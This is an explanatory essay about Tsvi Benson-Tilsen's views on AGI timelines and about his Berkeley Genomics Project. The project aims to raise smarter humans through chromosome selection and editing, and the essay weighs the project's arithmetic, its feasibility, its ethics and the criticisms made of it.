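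One commenter shared Benson-Tilsen's doubts about confident short timelines but thought he had picked the wrong weakness. The commenter argued that language models failed most clearly at getting things done. For example, Claude could not run a vending machine business as well as a schoolchild. Benson-Tilsen disagreed. He expected further training to fix much of this and would not have been surprised if AI took over such jobs, but he didn't see that as a sign that AGI was near. The evidence on practical work was still mixed a year later, when Wiblin (2026) called the gap between tidy and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

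### His tests and AI mathematics in 2026

Readers repeatedly asked Benson-Tilsen what an AI would have to do to change his mind. He disliked the question because people can often judge understanding well without being able to define it, and because he expected someone to satisfy the wording of a test while missing its point. For instance, a developer might train a small model on the inner workings of a large one and announce that the small model had needed very little data.

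He answered anyway, in a comment on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He predicted that over the next few years language models probably wouldn't, on their own, do insightful science or come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. He also thought they probably wouldn't match the models of the day with 300 times less training data, though he later said that 1,000 or 3,000 times would have been a better figure. He had in mind a model that performed as well as the best ones after reading about ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40. He told another reader that AGI would seem substantially closer if a model produced new concepts at the rate and quality of a human scientist.

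A commenter proposed a stricter test, in which an AI that had never seen any human mathematics would have to solve more than 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, starting from only the axioms of set theory. Benson-Tilsen said this would be "really crazy to see". The commenter then suggested that such a system might prove Cantor's theorem, that every set has more subsets than members. Benson-Tilsen was much less confident about this result, since a single proof might need few new concepts.

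He called the parts of a problem that need few new concepts "algebraic", and he expected AI to do very impressive things with them. The harder task is to invent concepts for understanding some material, then treat those concepts as the new material and begin again. He admitted he could misjudge how much of a given problem was algebraic.

In May 2026, Shapira discussed a GPT model's solution of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The "Off Switch" Debate*, and asked whether these were "the last days of human relevance". A problem that stayed open for 80 years is unlikely to have been wholly algebraic in Benson-Tilsen's sense, so the result is some evidence under his test about mathematical concepts. But he asked for many interesting concepts, and the solution to a single problem may need few, or need ideas with no use elsewhere.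 It would be better evidence if mathematicians adopted ideas from AI proofs in their own work.

The Erdős result does not address his test about data or meet the commenter's Olympiad test, because GPT models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics. It is relevant to insightful science only if mathematics counts as science, and it reveals little about whether AI can choose a good experiment or interpret a surprising measurement.

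The Erdős result does more to weaken the reasoning behind Benson-Tilsen's timelines. In 2025 he thought models lacked the makings of a strong mind, partly because they performed poorly on truly novel tasks. Demski agreed that they did, and reported that when he asked a model for a new theorem, its proof usually contained a hidden, basic logical error. Less than a year later, a model had settled a conjecture that had been open for 80 years. This also weakens Benson-Tilsen's answer to Shulman, which assumed that original thought has to come from a small number of people. If AI can supply some of it, the scarcest input can grow with computing power. The Erdős result is also a reason to raise his figure of around 20% by 2050, which appeared a month before Shapira discussed the result.

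He also had an argument for slow projects that would hold even if the figure were higher. Suppose everyone in the field correctly believes that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. If each funder then backs the projects that look best on that assumption, a project that would help in 30 years but not in ten gets no money, even though AGI might still take that long. He thought some people should work on such projects anyway, particularly people who could do nothing useful if AGI came in five years.

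## The Berkeley Genomics Project and the case for smarter humans

Benson-Tilsen's own slow project is to raise a generation of people much smarter than anyone now working on AI. In his appeal on Manifund, he wrote that his ultimate goal is to reduce the risk that AGI wipes out humanity. To that end, he wants to delay AGI and produce smarter people who could use the time to solve alignment. He thinks strong germline engineering is the only powerful way to produce such people that is both likely to work and likely to be feasible soon.

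The project does not work directly to bring about the delay. It depends on other people winning a pause, or on AGI turning out to be hard to build. But Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause also depends on projects like his, because without a long-term solution in progress, a pause holds off the danger without fixing its cause.

### Why he thinks brainpower is what's missing

Benson-Tilsen argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. He thinks an AI that wreaks havoc takes much less understanding to build than one that helps, just as cutting a patient open takes less knowledge than surgery. People who only want a more capable AI can also learn by trial and error, because they survive every failure until the AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Those trying to build a safe one may get a single attempt, so they have to understand the problem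 in advance. He therefore expects extra brainpower to help safety more than it helps the race to AGI.

He also applies Bostrom's "reversal test". If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent should reduce the risk. He admits that this isn't a proof. Critics can reject the first premise, since a slightly less intelligent population might well take longer to build AGI.

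He would prefer a method that worked on adults, and he says he would probably drop genetics to join a Manhattan Project with that aim. But nobody knows what change to an adult's brain would make them much smarter. To find out, researchers would have to get drugs, cells or electrodes past the skull and the brain's other defences, then wait months or years for each result. He thinks uploading, which Soares and Yudkowsky favoured, would take longer than genetics and be very dangerous.

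Genetics has a head start because billions of living people already carry the relevant variants, and researchers can compare their DNA with their abilities. The remaining work is mostly on stem cells, where experiments are quicker and often possible in animals. There is also a market, because many parents would pay to lower their children's risk of disease, and the same technology would also serve to raise intelligence.

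### Will they grow up in time?

Benson-Tilsen concedes that if AGI comes within 15 years, germline engineering will be almost useless against it. He expects the technology to become feasible within 5 to 20 years. If the first children born using it then need about 20 years to grow up, they would start work between about 2050 and 2065. He puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 20%, but he argues that the project is worthwhile even for people who expect AGI much sooner.

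Suppose that AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, that its arrival is fatal, and that the danger ends after *T* years, when smarter people find a solution. Humanity then survives with probability (1 − *h*)ᵀ. Finding the solution a year earlier removes one year of danger, and so does pausing AGI for a year, so in this model a year's progress on smarter people is worth as much as a year's delay to AGI. In practice the delay is worth a little more, because it also helps every other plan and gives everyone an extra year of life even if all the plans fail.

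Benson-Tilsen compared a solution in year 40 with one in year 50, at annual risks of 5% and 10%. The table also includes a 1% annual risk, which is close to his own forecast.

| Chance of AGI each year | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Gain from a solution ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |

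At a 10% annual risk, AGI is more likely than not to arrive within seven years, but speeding up the field by ten years still gains a percentage point. That would be a large benefit if it means a one-point higher chance of human survival. However, a small nonprofit is unlikely to speed up a whole field that much. A one-year speed-up gains about 0.7 points in the first two rows and less than 0.2 in the last. These figures assume that the smarter people are certain to succeed.

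Assuming a constant risk also favors the project. People who expect AGI within a few years usually think that most of the pieces are in place and that AI is speeding up AI research. If they are right, the annual risk rises, and there is almost no chance that AGI will still not have arrived by year 40. The argument works best for people who, like Benson-Tilsen, are unsure when AGI will come. For them, he adds that thousands of people already work on AI safety and almost nobody works on making humans smarter, so one more person makes a bigger difference there.

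### Choosing a genome

TsviBT divides the methods into selection, which assembles existing stretches of DNA into new combinations, and editing, which changes the DNA itself. Both need a target, usually a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants.

The simplest method is embryo selection, which companies already sell. A fertility clinic creates several embryos, reads their DNA, and lets the parents choose one with a high score. The gain is small, with Mother Jones citing a 2019 estimate in the journal *Cell* that screening five embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. Benson-Tilsen reserves the word "strong" for methods that could add roughly 30 points or greatly reduce the risk of several diseases.

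Embryo selection is weak because each embryo must be chosen whole, and its high-scoring chromosomes mostly cancel out its low-scoring ones. Chromosome selection would pick the best version of each chromosome separately. How much this could help can be estimated by treating the genome as 23 chromosomes of equal size whose scores vary independently. The best of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 2.5 points from choosing among five embryos therefore implies that their predicted IQs have a standard deviation of about 2.15 points.

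Each chromosome contributes 1/23 of the variance, so its standard deviation is 2.15/√23, or about 0.45 points. Choosing the best of five versions gains about 0.52 points, and doing this for all 23 chromosomes gains 12. In general, selecting chromosomes separately multiplies the gain from the same number of candidates by 23/√23 = √23, or about 4.8.

People actually have 46 chromosomes, 23 from each parent. In *Chromosome selection* (tsvibt, 2022), Benson-Tilsen counted all 46 separately, which gives a factor of about 6.8 and raises 2.5 points to 17, still well short of 30. More candidates, including chromosomes from donors, would help, as would several rounds of mixing and selection. He called the post lay speculation and listed flaws in its estimates, including the assumption that all chromosomes are equal.

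These calculations multiply whatever the polygenic score predicts, including its errors. They assume that the effects of variants add up without interactions, even in combinations more extreme than those in the people studied. They also assume that the variants cause higher intelligence and don't merely accompany it. In his 2025 survey, Benson-Tilsen used a correlation of 0.4 between score and IQ, but said that he had not evaluated the research on such scores. If the causal correlation is only 0.2, all his IQ estimates have to be halved. Scores also transfer imperfectly between ancestry groups, so some families would gain less until researchers collect more data.

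Nobody can yet make a baby by chromosome selection. Scientists would have to identify the chosen chromosomes, extract them from their cells without breaking them, and assemble them in a single cell. *High-Fidelity Human Chromosome Transfer and Elimination* (Petris, 2025) reported an important step, moving a human chromosome into an "assembly" cell, altering it there, and using it to replace its counterpart in other human cells with little genetic damage. Assembling a full set for an embryo would require doing something similar dozens of times.

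The resulting cell would also need the right epigenome, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and a healthy embryo needs both sets, which an ordinary stem cell lacks. Benson-Tilsen considers getting these marks right the main bottleneck. Researchers have grown working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice but not in humans. Chromosomes taken directly from sperm would already carry the right marks, but sperm pack their DNA so tightly that it is hard to access.

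Editing is further along, since tools such as CRISPR already change DNA in living cells. But intelligence depends on so many variants that a large gain would take many edits, probably over several rounds. Cells grown in a dish for that long pick up mutations and may lose their epigenetic marks. An edit can also put a variant near DNA that it did not evolve with. Selection mostly avoids this risk by keeping long stretches of DNA intact.

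### The organisation and its summits

The Berkeley Genomics Project publishes research and brings people together, while other groups do the laboratory work. On Manifund, Benson-Tilsen asked for up to two years' salary for himself, plus money for research contractors and events. Donors have since given enough to keep the project going. The project has begun a series of reports on chromosome selection, probably three in total. The first covers ways to tell chromosomes apart.

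After a small conference in April 2025, the project held its first Reproductive Frontiers Summit that June at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue used as a base by the rationalist community. About 100 scientists, entrepreneurs, investors and parents came. Speakers included the geneticist George Church, who appeared by video; the physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company; and the law professor Henry Greely, who has called the first births from edited embryos "criminally reckless". *Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 16–18, Berkeley* announced a second summit at the same venue, with experts on polygenic prediction, embryo editing, artificial wombs and regulation.

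Benson-Tilsen argues that the field needs such meetings because funding, regulation, science and public debate are each held back by a lack of progress in the others. The summits may help, but attendance figures don't measure their effect on the technology's progress.

### Prediction, safety and the law

Some scientists doubt that anyone can predict complex traits well enough. Fyodor Urnov, of the Innovative Genomics Institute at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mother Jones that calculating a polygenic score for schizophrenia is "near impossible". Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, said much the same about selecting embryos for intelligence, partly because a couple's embryos differ so little.

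Benson-Tilsen responds to von Stumm by proposing to choose smaller pieces of DNA from a larger pool. This solves the shortage of variation but does not correct any inaccuracy in the scores. For example, clever parents may pass on both certain variants and a good education, so a variant can seem to raise IQ when the education was the cause. He maintains that existing data are probably good enough to give a child a world-class intellect, though he has not evaluated the research on IQ scores.

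The safety problem is most serious for editing. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it could miss a mistake, which the child could then pass on to later generations. Newer editors make far fewer errors, but in May 2025 the leaders of three gene and cell therapy organisations estimated that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade". If they are right, the first enhanced researchers would not start work until after about 2055.

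Benson-Tilsen has proposed a primate research centre to check that new methods produce healthy offspring. But he thinks reprogenetics, his term for technology that lets parents make genomic choices, probably doesn't need full trials to show that it raises intelligence, because living people already provide the data. This is doubtful for the strongest methods, which are meant to produce combinations of variants that hardly anyone alive has.

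For about ten years, Congress has also used a rider on federal spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one in the United States. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" while the public debate continued. Benson-Tilsen expects the legal obstacles to give way once scientists show that the technology is safe and effective, but the rider blocks the clinical trials that would provide the final evidence.

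### Eugenics and unequal access

Several participants told Undark that attendees at the 2025 summit included Cremieux Recueil, a pseudonymous blogger whom the magazine describes as a race science enthusiast. Benson-Tilsen would neither confirm nor deny this, and the summit's rules barred people from identifying attendees. One guest's presence is weak evidence of what the organisers believe, but the project asks the public to trust its intentions, and a guest like this makes that harder.

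*Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* is Benson-Tilsen's fullest reply to the charge of eugenics. He traces the historical movement's abuses to the idea that some group can decide which traits are good and then make sure that future children have them. He thinks coercion alone doesn't explain what was wrong, because a government that paid only light-skinned people to have children would force nobody but would still be acting wrongly. In his alternative, parents decide for their own children, and the state stays out of all but extreme cases. He compares this to free speech, where people can agree that some statements are better than others without wanting the government to enforce the better ones.

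Hurlbut's objection is harder for Benson-Tilsen to answer, because it concerns pressure on parents that does not come from a government. Hurlbut gave the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to choose a lighter skin colour for a child. Benson-Tilsen proposes neutral counselling, privacy and rules against genetic discrimination. These measures would reduce the pressure, but parents would still know that other people's children were getting an advantage.

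Another tension is that he wants these children partly for what they might do about AI, yet he insisted in the announcement of the 2026 summit that the field is "not for intelligence amplification, existential risk reduction, or anything about AGI". In his view, it exists for children and their families, and anyone drawn to it by AI risk must put that purpose first. He therefore cannot tell parents to choose intelligence or their children to work on alignment. He has to hope that enough of them will want to, which makes the plan more humane but less certain to work.

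The leaders of the same three organisations also warned that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap and widely available, and suggests using open licensing and antitrust law to stop anyone from controlling it. He argues that if everyone becomes more capable, the majority who don't want AGI will be better able to restrain the minority who are building it. If only a few people have access, they may escape that restraint. When Mother Jones asked him what would stop billionaires from capturing the technology, he paused for a long time, then conceded that he had no great answer and hadn't thought about the question much.

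### Would they build AGI instead?

Rafe Kennedy gave the project $7,000 but worried that it might make the danger from AI worse. He guessed that sufficiently smart people would cut the risk to humanity's survival by about half if they came of age in time. But polygenic scores may become unreliable at the extremes, so responsible practitioners would probably aim only a little beyond the smartest people who have ever lived. Kennedy thought the mathematician John von Neumann was more intelligent than the founders of the AI risk field, and feared that von Neumann would have worked on making AI more powerful. He noted that scores predict personality poorly, which would make it hard to screen out unusual cruelty or a desire to dominate.

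Benson-Tilsen answers that most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, and that smarter people would see the danger sooner, just as a person who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He accepts that brilliant people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. AI researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people plainly more capable and better informed than themselves. And if human geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI.

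He also replies that a society in which clever people end up doing dangerous work has a problem that needs more brainpower to solve. This reply is weaker, because the newcomers would face the same incentives, and many might join AI companies before anyone had fixed those incentives. Understanding the danger may not deter them either. Mother Jones points out that some billionaires are building AI even though they admit it could cause human extinction. Benson-Tilsen still thinks amplification would help on balance, but he acknowledges reasons to fear the opposite and wants more research on the question.

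Kaarel Hänni, another supporter on Manifund, wants smarter people for a different purpose. He thinks humans should keep getting smarter indefinitely and never build AGI. He compares building it to making "an alien god" and hoping that it stays kind. Benson-Tilsen wasn't sure he agreed. He replied that ten geniuses in a basement could in principle solve alignment, whereas stopping AGI research would mean persuading a vast number of people. He added that if nobody managed to stop the research but AGI proved hard to build, the world would still urgently need a technical solution.

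He said he mostly shared Hänni's long-term vision and granted that alignment might be harder than reaching worldwide agreement. In that case, the project would not depend on anyone solving alignment. Smarter people could help by working out how to keep a ban in force for generations and providing the cures and discoveries that others hope to get from AGI.
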